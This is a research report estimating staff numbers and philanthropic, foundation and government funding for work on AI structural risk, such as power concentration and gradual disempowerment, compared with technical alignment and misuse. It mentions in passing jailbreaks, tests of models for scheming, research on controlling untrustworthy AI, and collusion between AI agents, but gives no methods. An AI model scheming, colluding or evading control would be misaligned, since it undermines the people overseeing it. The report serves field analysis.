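- Vincent Conitzer's research group and a company called Softmax have 8 and 3 under "multi-agent alignment".
- Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, has 8 in the non-technical table.

These entries add up to 26 FTEs, or about 2% of McAleese's total, but not everyone at these organisations works on structural risk.

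80,000 Hours says it is aware of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations working on extreme power concentration, and that even fewer work on it full time. Its career guide also puts the number in the tens, but readers can't check the source because the footnote cites a table of historical economic data, apparently by mistake.

A 2026 LessWrong post on the ways AI could concentrate power gives a lower estimate of perhaps a dozen people working on the problem full time. It lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, and mentions some scattered work elsewhere. The author, who works with EuroSafeAI and invites interested readers to get in touch, probably knows the field well but also has a reason to stress how few people work in it.

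80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how many people work on gradual disempowerment. It lists four organisations where someone might do relevant research: ACS, Forethought, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. The list is meant for job seekers, and it includes a large grantmaker and a research organisation that covers many other subjects. Both 80,000 Hours and the LessWrong author leave out at least one specialised group, which AHA Labs' *AI for Human Agency* (2026) describes as dedicated to reducing the effects of gradual disempowerment on high-stakes decisions.

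Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates FTEs by research agenda instead of by organisation. The agenda closest to gradual disempowerment, described under *Aligning what?*, has an estimated 5–10 FTEs. It treats institutions, economies and cultures as things that need aligning, along with individual AI systems. The review also estimates 5 FTEs for aligning AI with human practices and institutions, and 5–10 for deriving an AI system's values from a social contract. These numbers are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They also deliberately left out policy, strategy and indirect risk, including most of Forethought's work.

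### Why the estimates differ

Part-time work could explain most of the gap between "a few dozen" and "perhaps a dozen". If 36 people each spent a third of their time on power concentration, they would amount to 12 FTEs, so the two estimates may describe much the same group. The difference would still matter to a funder, because 36 people who already know the subject could do more work on it fairly quickly if paid to.

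The count also depends on how organizations are labeled. McAleese lists the Meaning Alignment Institute, with 3 FTEs, under "value learning", which sounds like ordinary technical alignment. But the institute's research plan, *Full Stack Alignment*, covers democratic oversight of AI and keeping the economy aligned with human flourishing. The plan describes the institute as a small nonprofit that coordinates a larger group of researchers and policymakers at many institutions. A count based on the institute's team page would miss these people, who do some of the work.

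Counting everyone at an organisation can instead produce an overcount. The Arb Research survey lists people or projects from ACS, Softmax, the Meaning Alignment Institute and the AI Objectives Institute under the agenda that it estimates has 5–10 FTEs. McAleese estimates that the same four organisations have 27 FTEs in total. If both estimates are right, these organisations spend at most about 37% of their staff time on that agenda.

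Finally, all of these figures include only people the estimator has heard of, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. 80,000 Hours probably hears about researchers connected with AI safety sooner than about, for example, a political scientist who has started to study AI and coups at a university with no links to the field. The two lists of organisations have only Forethought in common. Some difference is expected because they cover different topics, but with so little overlap, both are probably incomplete. Capture-recapture methods use this kind of overlap to estimate how many people are missing from all the lists.

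### A count by organisation

To keep the assumptions in a rough count visible, we can start with each organisation's staff and estimate how many FTEs fit each definition. Most of the staff figures in the table below are McAleese's from 2025, but some organisations have newer or more detailed information available.

The *Natural and artificial intelligence* page of the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague lists five contributors to the research that Jan Kulveit coordinates, the same number that McAleese gives for ACS. Their subjects include how AI systems interact with each other and with people, which belongs in the middle count, but also models of AI risk in general. The page doesn't list how much time each person contributes. The table includes an assumed 3–5 FTEs in the middle count, of which 1–3 also belong in the narrow one.

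Forethought has grown since McAleese's analysis, which lists the Forethought Foundation, founded in 2018. According to the launch post, *Forethought*, the present organisation is a new team that began in mid-2024 and used the old foundation to set up its operations. In October 2026 its *About us* page named 13 people, nine of them researchers. Its remit is much wider than structural risk and includes controlling powerful AI systems and deciding what rights to give digital minds. For example, the page for one researcher, the philosopher *William MacAskill*, lists articles from early 2026 on world government and an international project to build advanced AI, both of which bear on who holds power, and others on AI character and moral public goods. For the middle count, the table includes an assumed one-third to two-thirds of the nine researchers' time.

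The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is harder to divide. McAleese gives it 40 FTEs. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* mentions five research topics. The governance of AI agents could belong in the middle count, and the economic impacts of AI only in the broad one. The other three topics are risks from the most advanced models, good practice for their developers, and regulation. If GovAI divided its staff equally between the five, agent governance would have 8 FTEs. Some of that work may be about controlling a single agent rather than how many agents interact, so the table uses a range of 0–8.

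EuroSafeAI and AHA Labs each get an assumed staff of one to three people.

| Organisation | Staff | Narrow (FTEs) | Middle (FTEs) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | 5 | 1–3 | 3–5 | Mostly interacting AI systems, partly disempowerment |
| AHA Labs | 1–3 (assumed) | 1–3 | 1–3 | All work is on gradual disempowerment |
| Forethought | 9 researchers | 0–2 | 3–6 | A third to two-thirds on power and related topics |
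| Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities | 20 | 0–2 | 0–2 | At most one person at each |
| Formation Research | 2 | 0 | 1–2 | Lock-in overlaps with power concentration |
| EuroSafeAI | 1–3 (assumed) | 0 | 1–3 | All work is on power concentration |
| Softmax | 3 | 0 | 1–3 | Interacting AI agents |
| Vincent Conitzer's group | 8 | 0 | 2–8 | Interacting AI agents, perhaps among other topics |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | 3 | 0 | 1–3 | Coordination between agents, and oversight of AI |
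| AI Objectives Institute | 16 | 0 | 0–5 | Up to about a third of its work |
| GovAI | 40 | 0 | 0–8 | Up to a fifth of its work |
| **Total** | | **2–10** | **13–48** | |

Most of the uncertainty in the middle count comes from GovAI, the AI Objectives Institute and Conitzer's group, which account for 21 of the 48 FTEs at the top of the range but only 2 of the 13 at the bottom. The three organisations named in the LessWrong post total 5–11 FTEs, and adding some scattered work brings this close to the post's estimate of "perhaps a dozen". This is only weak confirmation, because the table includes EuroSafeAI and Formation Research partly on the basis of that post.

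The table also leaves out people who work on structural risk at universities, AI companies and government agencies that have no team devoted to it. Ten academics who each spent half their time on gradual disempowerment would add 5 FTEs, raising the narrow count from 2–10 to 7–15. That would be a large change for a field of this size, but it would make little difference to a comparison with technical safety.

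McAleese's figure of 604 technical FTEs is about 13 to 46 times the middle count and 60 to 300 times the narrow one. The counts overlap slightly because his technical table also includes ACS, Formation Research, Softmax, Conitzer's group and the Meaning Alignment Institute, but these groups total only 21 FTEs. His figure is also older than some of the others. At the 21% annual growth he estimated for technical safety, it would have reached about 730 FTEs by September 2026.

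These ratios are too imprecise to use in the neglectedness formula with much confidence, but only a very large error would reverse the comparison. On the middle definition, the table would have to be missing more than 550 full-time structural risk researchers for the field to match technical safety. The broad definition, which includes work from economics and political science, might well add that many.

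### Misuse and AI ethics

Similar figures for misuse and AI ethics are harder to get from McAleese's analysis, because he counted AI safety organisations and neither field fits neatly within that category. His closest category to misuse is "AI security", where he lists five organisations with 21 FTEs in total. Taken literally, this would make the misuse field about as small as the middle count for structural risk.

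Much of the work on misuse is counted under other headings, so that conclusion would be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, studies whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, but McAleese puts its 50 technical FTEs under "evals" (tests of what models can do). He told one commenter that the largest group of technical staff works on subjects such as alignment, robustness and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), which are relevant to both misalignment and misuse. The Arb Research survey doesn't provide a total either, because it excludes misuse, although it has an entry on testing whether models know how to make biological or chemical weapons.

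The 21 FTEs are therefore a minimum for misuse. Anyone making a fuller count would need to divide the staff who test and safeguard models between misuse and misalignment, though many of them work on both. They would also have to decide whether to include cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists whose work now involves AI. Most of these specialists work outside AI safety organisations, and including them could make the count for misuse much larger than the count for technical alignment.

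The nearest proxy for AI ethics in McAleese's tables is the staff of three organisations that work on the social effects of AI. He gives 15 FTEs each to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, and 25 to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a total of 55. But he was estimating how many of their staff worked on AI safety, not ethics. A member of the Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on governing very advanced AI, and that the centre covers a wide range of subjects across governance, ethics and the humanities. The total also leaves out university departments, where much ethics research takes place.

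Another way to estimate how many people work on AI ethics is to count the distinct authors at a meeting such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where many researchers in the field publish. This would include academics outside ethics organisations, but it would count a student with one paper the same as someone who has worked on the subject full time for years. It would also miss campaigners and policy staff who don't write conference papers. A fair comparison would need the same kind of count for structural risk, since comparing several hundred conference authors with 13–48 FTEs would exaggerate the difference.

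Counting researchers by how they describe themselves has a similar weakness. McAleese found 45 people with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. He takes this as evidence that the field has grown. It probably has, but some of the increase may come from people who were already doing the work and have since added the tag.

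## How much do AI safety funders give to structural risk?

Philanthropists who fund AI safety gave more than $500 million in 2025, but the largest don't report how much went to structural risk. Grants specifically for structural risk come to a few million dollars. Much of the remaining money supports whole organisations, so an unknown part of it also pays for structural work. In 2026, several funders invited proposals on power concentration and on interacting AI agents, and total donations to AI safety were on course to triple.

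### The total for AI safety

The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a website where people post project proposals and donors choose which to fund. Its staff based the figures on published grants, job advertisements and some private communications, and describe many of them as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
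| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
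| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m |
| **Sum of the rows** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 sum, so a modest error in its row would change the sum more than a large error in most of the others. Some of the 2026 figures are only targets, such as Longview's $200 million, which comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

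The sums are approximate, partly because the same money can appear in two rows. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact. BlueDot trains people to work on AI safety and now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, about 30% of Manifund's total for the year. Manifund thinks this double counting doesn't change the overall picture much.

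Double counting could become more common as donors cooperate. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, lets several donors pay for the same project in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one donor is giving $10 million, another is giving $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project. They would pay $200,000 and $100,000. If the donors and the platform all reported the grant, a list of funders would count it as $600,000. Coefficient's row may also include gifts that other donors report as their own. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, more than $200 million of its giving across all causes came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

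Unpublished grants have the opposite effect. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, but by November the grant was still missing from its public database. Entries already in the database can also change. Manifund's total for one of Coefficient's funds in 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

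Some rows also include work on other problems. Manifund calculated its $409 million figure by adding $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for AI to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recipients include groups that work on longevity, feeding people after disasters, and animal communication.

Coefficient Giving's own total is different. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and strengthening organisations), up from $168 million in 2024. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone.

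The $58 million difference between $409 million and $351 million isn't a reliable estimate of Coefficient's spending on governance and structural risk. The $409 million omits unpublished grants and includes some work unrelated to AI. The $351 million is more than the database's total for the AI fund, so it must include grants missing from the database. Its description also doesn't mention policy, which has its own staff at Coefficient. If structural work is mostly research on policy and institutions, much of it could lie outside that figure.

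Both figures count commitments, which can cover several years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, for example, or about $23 million a year. Comparing one year's commitments with one year's staffing would therefore overstate AI safety's funding per person.

### Calls for work on structural risk

Funding for structural risk is easiest to identify in calls for proposals, because the funder states the subject in advance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, issued an early one in 2024. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a programme of up to $4 million that funded 13 projects. If they shared the full $4 million, the average grant was about $308,000. The institute had expected project budgets of $100,000 to $500,000, which for 13 projects would total $1.3 million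 to $6.5 million over up to three years.

The projects vary a good deal. Formation Research received money to estimate the likelihood of lock-in, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* received money to investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. Another grant paid for a framework for weighing competition against national security in antitrust cases. All three grants belong in the middle count.

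The Center for AI Safety received a grant to organise research on safeguards that users can't easily remove from openly released models. The institute reasoned that open models could spread economic power more widely if they were harder to misuse. Someone who saw only the research would probably classify it as work on misuse.

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call on extreme power concentration could be much larger. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, lasting 6 to 18 months. It also offered to pay for individuals to move into the field, for example by buying professors out of their teaching. The call set no total budget, but one typical grant in each of its twelve priority areas would cost $1.2 million to $24 million a year in total. Manifund's November list includes no awards from the call.

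Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, ran a funding call on multi-agent safety with Google DeepMind, Google.org, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Together they offered up to $10 million, in grants of at most $1 million each. Some of this money comes from a company and a government, so not all of it is philanthropy. The funders had named no recipients by 1 November.

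The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin supports a wider range of work. The technology investor Jan Beckers launched it in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. Manifund lists six subjects:

- loss of control
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- power concentration
- international agreements and ways to verify them
- AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour

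The subject of gradual effects sounds close to gradual disempowerment, but it could also include a study of how chatbots affect children's social skills, which would belong only in the broad count. If the fund divided its money equally among its subjects, and both this one and power concentration counted as structural risk, structural risk would get a third of the money, or about €2.4–5.6 million a year. GTR's earlier grantees give little reason to expect an even split. They include Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and an initiative for AI whistleblowers.

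Astralis Foundation's funding call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), is harder to classify. It offers around $10 million, in collaboration with the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, for work on "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China that could still influence AI. Its premise is that AI is more likely to be safe and widely beneficial if more democracies shape it. A project on how middle powers could gain bargaining power would count as work on power concentration, for the same reason as research on computing power across democracies, but a project on using them as neutral inspectors of a safety agreement probably wouldn't. Applications closed on 23 October and decisions could take up to eight weeks, so some of the money may not be paid out until 2027.

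Macroscopic could be a larger source of funding for structural risk than any of these calls. Its three interests within AI safety are misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced AI systems, and cooperation belongs in the middle count. If Macroscopic had divided its $30 million for 2025 equally between the three, cooperation would have received $10 million, more than the Future of Life Institute's entire programme. But Macroscopic does not publish a breakdown, and the only AI programme named on its staff page is governance.

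### Freedom and fairness at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how misleading a category's name can be. The fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him, and they agreed to pay $34.10 million and $29.03 million of the main round. The fund divided the $63.13 million among recipients on the advice of three groups of evaluators, which it calls tracks:

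| Source of recommendation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $31.22m |
| Main Track | $13.49m |
| A synthetic average of the evaluators | $10.40m |
| Fairness Track | $8.02m |

The names of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks suggest values that power concentration threatens. If both tracks counted as structural, the field would have received $39.24 million, or 62% of the round. Interest in structural risk would also seem to have risen suddenly in 2026, because the Freedom Track alone received about ten times what the fund had expected.

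The tracks, however, are groups of evaluators, not topics. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026), the fund chose separate evaluators to focus on each value, and every eligible application can go to all the tracks. An evaluator who cares about freedom may therefore recommend a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the previous year's three tracks as parts of a single round with twelve evaluators.

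The recipients are therefore better evidence than the tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists them all, with the amount each donor is paying. The largest grants went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum ($3.7 million), Oath Technologies ($3.0 million) and Atlas Computing ($2.8 million). Several recipients of smaller grants were in the earlier head count of people working on structural risk, including ACS ($1.58 million), the research group behind *Gradual Disempowerment*.

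### The problem of general support

Nearly every entry on the fund's list gives the purpose as "general support", which means the recipient can spend the money on any of its work. This leaves no record of which subject the money paid for.

ACS's $1.58 million can reasonably count in three ways. If the donors gave it because of *Gradual Disempowerment*, all of it could count as structural. If a count includes only grants with a structural purpose on record, none of it does. A compromise is to use a relevance weight, the fraction of a recipient's work that is credited to the problem. With gᵢ for each grant and wᵢ for its weight, the total S is

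S = Σ wᵢ × gᵢ

If ACS's grant money is divided in the same proportions as its people, the head count's estimates put 60–100% of the grant in the middle count and 20–60% in the narrow one. This adds $0.95–1.58 million to the middle count and $0.32–0.95 million to the narrow one.

The table below applies this method to nine recipients. Five are in the head count, and their weights come from the estimates made there. The other four could plausibly have any weight between 0 and 1, because their names or fields suggest structural work but the grants don't specify any.

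| Recipient | 2026 grant | Middle-count weight | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Institutions Project | $2.19m | 0–1 | $0–2.19m |
| ACS | $1.58m | 0.6–1 | $0.95–1.58m |
| GovAI | $0.83m | 0–0.2 | $0–0.17m |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $0.36m | 0–1 | $0–0.36m |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0.35m | 0–1 | $0–0.35m |
| AI Objectives Institute | $0.31m | 0–0.31 | $0–0.10m |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $0.16m | 0.33–1 | $0.05–0.16m |
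| Modeling Cooperation | $0.11m | 0–1 | $0–0.11m |
| Softmax | $0.09m | 0.33–1 | $0.03–0.09m |
| **Total** | **$5.98m** | | **$1.0–5.1m** |

The middle count for the round is therefore about $1.0–5.1 million, or 2–8% of the money. The grant to the Effective Institutions Project makes up more than 40% of the top figure, so leaving it out would nearly halve that figure. Even if all $5.1 million had come from the Freedom Track, it would be about a sixth of that track's total.

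Earmarked grants would be an imperfect measure of spending on structural risk, because an organisation can move its own money elsewhere when it receives one. Suppose an organisation spends $500,000 a year of its own money on structural research and $500,000 on other work. A donor then gives it $300,000 for structural research only. The organisation could put the donation into that research, move $300,000 of its own money to other work, and still spend $500,000 on structural risk. The donor would record $300,000 in new funding for structural risk, although spending on it had not changed.

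The same problem is much more serious for Coefficient, because its grants are so large. One per cent of its $409 million is $4.1 million, roughly what the Future of Life Institute offered for its entire programme. Such a sum could go unnoticed within a large grant like Epoch AI's $68 million, part of which will pay for new work on the economics of AI. If a tenth of the grant went to that work, that would be about $2.3 million a year. All of it would belong in the broad count, but it would not appear in the grant's headline purpose.

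### Trace and automatic labels

A large database of grants could in principle replace this guesswork. In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, which combines grant records from funders' websites, American tax filings and other sources. At launch it held over 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. By 1 November it had more than 4,900, worth $3.5 billion, from over 800 funders. Manifund adds old grants as well as new ones, so the increase doesn't measure growth in giving.

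Trace lets users sort the grants by cause area, but Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the tags and that some may be wrong. This would be a minor problem for a common subject such as alignment, where errors in both directions would partly cancel, but it could badly distort the count for a rare one. Suppose that 2% of 4,900 grants, or 98, are about structural risk, and that the software correctly tags 90% of those but wrongly tags 5% of the rest. It would find 88 of the real ones and add 240 false ones, making the field look more than three times its true size.

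Some of the money in Trace isn't linked to a project, because Manifund enters its best guess at a yearly total for funders that don't publish their grants. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since it began, but has individual records for only 9% of that, so tags can't show what the other $43 million or so paid for.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists grants made by people Manifund has given a budget to spend at their discretion. The largest in the 2025 cycle was $200,000 to Forethought, which the head count includes because of its work on power. If a third to two-thirds of the money supported that work, the grant would add about $67,000–133,000 to the middle count. It was paid in February 2026, so it counts toward 2025 only if grants are dated by Manifund's budget cycle rather than by payment.

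### A range for structural risk

Without a breakdown from Coefficient, the best way to estimate structural spending is from the number of people it pays for. If one FTE costs $150,000–300,000 a year, including overheads, the 2–10 FTEs in the narrow count cost $0.3–3 million a year and the 13–48 in the middle count cost $2.0–14.4 million. ACS's latest grant would come to about $316,000 per contributor if it lasted a year, slightly above the assumed range for one FTE.

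The middle count also needs to include some money that isn't covered by the head count. The estimates for the new calls start at zero because the funders may not pay anything out in 2026.

| Middle count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in the head count | $2.0–14.4m | $2.0–14.4m |
| Future of Life Institute grants | $0.4–6.5m | $0–2.2m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund recipients outside the head count | $0–1.6m | $0–3.0m |
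| Macroscopic, on cooperation between AI systems | $0–10m | $0–33.3m |
| Longview's call | none | $0–24m |
| Multi-agent safety call | none | $0–10m |
| Middle powers call | none | $0–10m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $0–3.3m |
| **Total** | **$2–33m** | **$2–100m** |

The high totals are generous because they include every doubtful grant in full and one $2 million grant from Longview in each priority area. They are also based on Macroscopic spending a third of its money on cooperation, although its $100 million for 2026 also has to cover animal welfare and other causes. Some money is counted twice because Macroscopic is helping to run the middle powers call. The totals could still be too low, mainly if Coefficient supports a substantial group of structural researchers whom the head count missed.

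The estimates for technical alignment and misuse are equally rough. McAleese's technical count falls to 464 FTEs if we exclude staff at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, whom philanthropists don't pay. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $70 million, which can serve as a low estimate for alignment. The $351 million that Coefficient committed in 2025 is a higher estimate, though it includes security and fieldbuilding. For misuse, the 21 FTEs in McAleese's "AI security" category would cost only about $3 million. Coefficient's biosecurity grants came to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, but many of them would be worth making even if AI didn't exist.

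| Area | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk, narrow count | $0.3–3m | $0.3–5m |
| Structural risk, middle count | $2–33m | $2–100m |
| Technical alignment | $70–351m | $230m to over $1bn |
| Misuse | $3–65m | $3m to over $150m |

Alignment receives more than twice as much as structural risk even on the estimates most favourable to structural risk, and the true ratio is probably much higher. The low figure for alignment in 2026 comes from only two recipients, Resolution and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. The ranges for misuse and structural risk overlap so much that they don't show which receives more from these funders.

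The clearest change in 2026 is that funders are asking for more work on power concentration and interacting agents. If they pay out most of what they have offered, the middle count could triple, but its share of AI safety funding might not rise because total funding is growing just as fast. At the top of the ranges, the share would be about 6% in 2025 and 5% in 2026.

The narrow count has changed much less. None of the new calls is mainly about gradual disempowerment, and the top of the narrow range rose because it includes one of GTR's six subjects in full. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution equals 32 years of spending under the narrow count, at $5 million a year.

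## What do other foundations, governments and AI companies spend?

Much of the money for research on AI and society comes from outside AI safety philanthropy. A coalition of American foundations has committed $500 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $250 million to work on AI's economic effects. Governments and AI companies also fund this research. Including these sums could make the broad count many times larger. But most of this money has only been promised, and the projects funders have described so far deal almost entirely with present or near-term effects.

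### Humanity AI

Ten foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025. One of them, the MacArthur Foundation, describes it as a $500 million, five-year initiative to give people a stake in the future of AI. The other members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. Its five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The foundations' examples of security include driverless cars and automated loan decisions, so that priority is closer to AI ethics than to work on cyberattacks or weapons.

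The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. But members will make many of the grants themselves, from their own budgets. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must fund at least one of the five priorities. A grant to protect artists' copyright could therefore count towards the $500 million even if the foundation would have made it anyway.

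The members also pay into a shared fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* covers the fund's first awards, from May 2026. Recipients got $8 million of the $18 million in the title, and the fund set aside the other $10 million for a later call for proposals. The $8 million is 1.6% of the five-year pledge, although members may have given much more on their own.

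Ten organisations received $500,000 each. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The project will start with discussions in public libraries about how communities can have a say in AI. The AI Now Institute will do policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The Pulitzer Center will train journalists to report on AI, and Student Defense will write guidance for universities adopting AI.

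Only four of the grant descriptions mention research, analysis or building knowledge: those for AI Now, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Partnership on AI. These grants total $2 million, so between $2 million and $8 million belongs in the broad count, depending on how much advocacy and public discussion counts as research. None of the descriptions mentions gradual disempowerment. AI Civics comes closest, because it is about who directs AI, but it deals with public participation today. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with whether participation would still matter once institutions no longer needed people.

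The coalition's motives are closer to structural risk than its grants are. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said at the launch that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders, which is a worry about concentrated power. If funding is counted by motive, the whole $100 million a year could go in the middle count, three times the highest estimate for AI safety funders in 2025. Very little of the first $8 million would qualify if it were counted by subject instead.

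The later call is unlikely to change this much, because it excludes projects that are mainly research. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, lasting up to three years, for community-led projects, such as workers organising for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace. This organising may do more to preserve human influence than another paper would, but it adds little to a count of research. If every grant lasted three years, the $10 million would come to about $3.3 million a year.

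### From pledge to payment

There is a large gap between what the OpenAI Foundation has pledged and what it has paid. The figures below cover all its programmes, including medical research. They come from Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing; Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*; and Manifund, which cites *Inside Philanthropy*.

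| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Assets at the end of 2025, nearly all in OpenAI shares and rights to shares | about $167bn |
| Pledge for AI resilience and life sciences, with no end date | $25bn |
| Planned investment over one year, from mid-2026 | over $1bn |
| Announced by late September 2026 | $815m |
| Approved in grant agreements by then | over $750m |
| Paid out by then | nearly $200m |

By late September, recipients had received about a quarter of what the Foundation had announced. The one-year goal of $1 billion includes approved agreements as well as payments, so treating it as a year's spending could overstate payments several times over. The Foundation has since moved quickly. TMTPost's December brief, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reports approvals of $1 billion over eight months and payments of several hundred million dollars.

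Funders also pay at different times. Humanity AI plans to pay its open-call grants at the start where it can. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI security, normally pays only after a project has finished and the institute has approved the final report. Two grants awarded on the same day could therefore appear in different years' accounts. A fair comparison would use either the amounts both funders awarded or the amounts both paid.

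Estimates of AI safety spending depend on what a grant funds as well as when it is paid. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations in 2025, but Manifund lists its AI safety giving that year as zero. The figures are compatible because the money went to community organisations as unrestricted grants, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, which provide local services, arts and journalism and are exploring how AI might help them.

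Other large sums pay for using AI. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation are putting $50 million into helping cities improve public services with AI. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others who help Americans in difficulty. A search for grants that mention AI and society would wrongly count these projects as research on AI's effects.

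### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience and economic programmes

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the programme, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only one part of the problem. That is also the usual reason for working on structural risk. But the programme starts with four other priorities:

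- preventing engineered pandemics
- protecting critical computer systems
- making AI models safe
- studying AI's effects on young people

The first two mostly concern misuse, and the third is largely technical alignment. Only the fourth, which covers young people's learning, development and relationships, is research on society. It would receive about $33 million if the $130 million were divided equally. Some of that would belong in the broad count, but the studies focus on the effects of products that children already use. The Foundation had not published the recipients by 1 November, so the real split could be quite different.

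A separate programme on the economy is much closer to the argument about gradual disempowerment. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, commits an initial $250 million to it across three areas. The first is better measurement, such as tracking whether the gains from AI go to workers, consumers, governments or owners of capital. The second is help for people whose jobs change, including wage insurance and support while they look for work. The third is long-term economic security if gains become highly concentrated or wages make up a much smaller share of income.

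For that last case, Siddarth and Zaremba want to test public wealth funds, taxes that fall more on capital than on labour, and other ways to give people a lasting claim on growth. These would replace lost wages, but people could still be comfortable and have little influence. They also want people to have a voice in how the economy changes, and note that workers may lose bargaining power if labour's share of income falls. A project on public voice or workers' bargaining power could belong in the middle count, or even the narrow one if it focused directly on how people keep their influence.

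The programme will also fund simulations in which many AI agents represent people and firms. A keyword search for "multi-agent" would probably count these as work on interacting AI agents, although they forecast the economy and may not cover the risks of deploying such agents.

The $250 million has no stated time period. Over five years it would be $50 million a year, and over two years $125 million a year. Siddarth and Zaremba planned to announce the first projects later in 2026. Some of the money will pay for the Foundation's own staff. Manifund's matching figure for the Foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 is a separate estimate, based on the resilience grants and the Foundation's overall spending plans.

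### Government grants

The UK runs one of the few public programmes aimed specifically at AI's effects on social systems. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* sets out £8.5 million for it, first announced in May 2024. The first phase was worth £4 million (about $5.4 million at $1.34 to the pound), for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, and the AI Security Institute has since selected 20. The remaining £4.5 million was meant for later phases, so it should count as spending only once the government awards it.

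The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to show which projects were in scope. Helping people recognise trustworthy sources when AI output is unreliable qualified because it changes the system around the model, but training a model to be more factual did not, because it changes the model itself. Other suggested topics included workers' skills, trust in democracy, excessive reliance on AI, market structure and collusion between AI agents. Research on collusion between AI agents would belong in the middle count.

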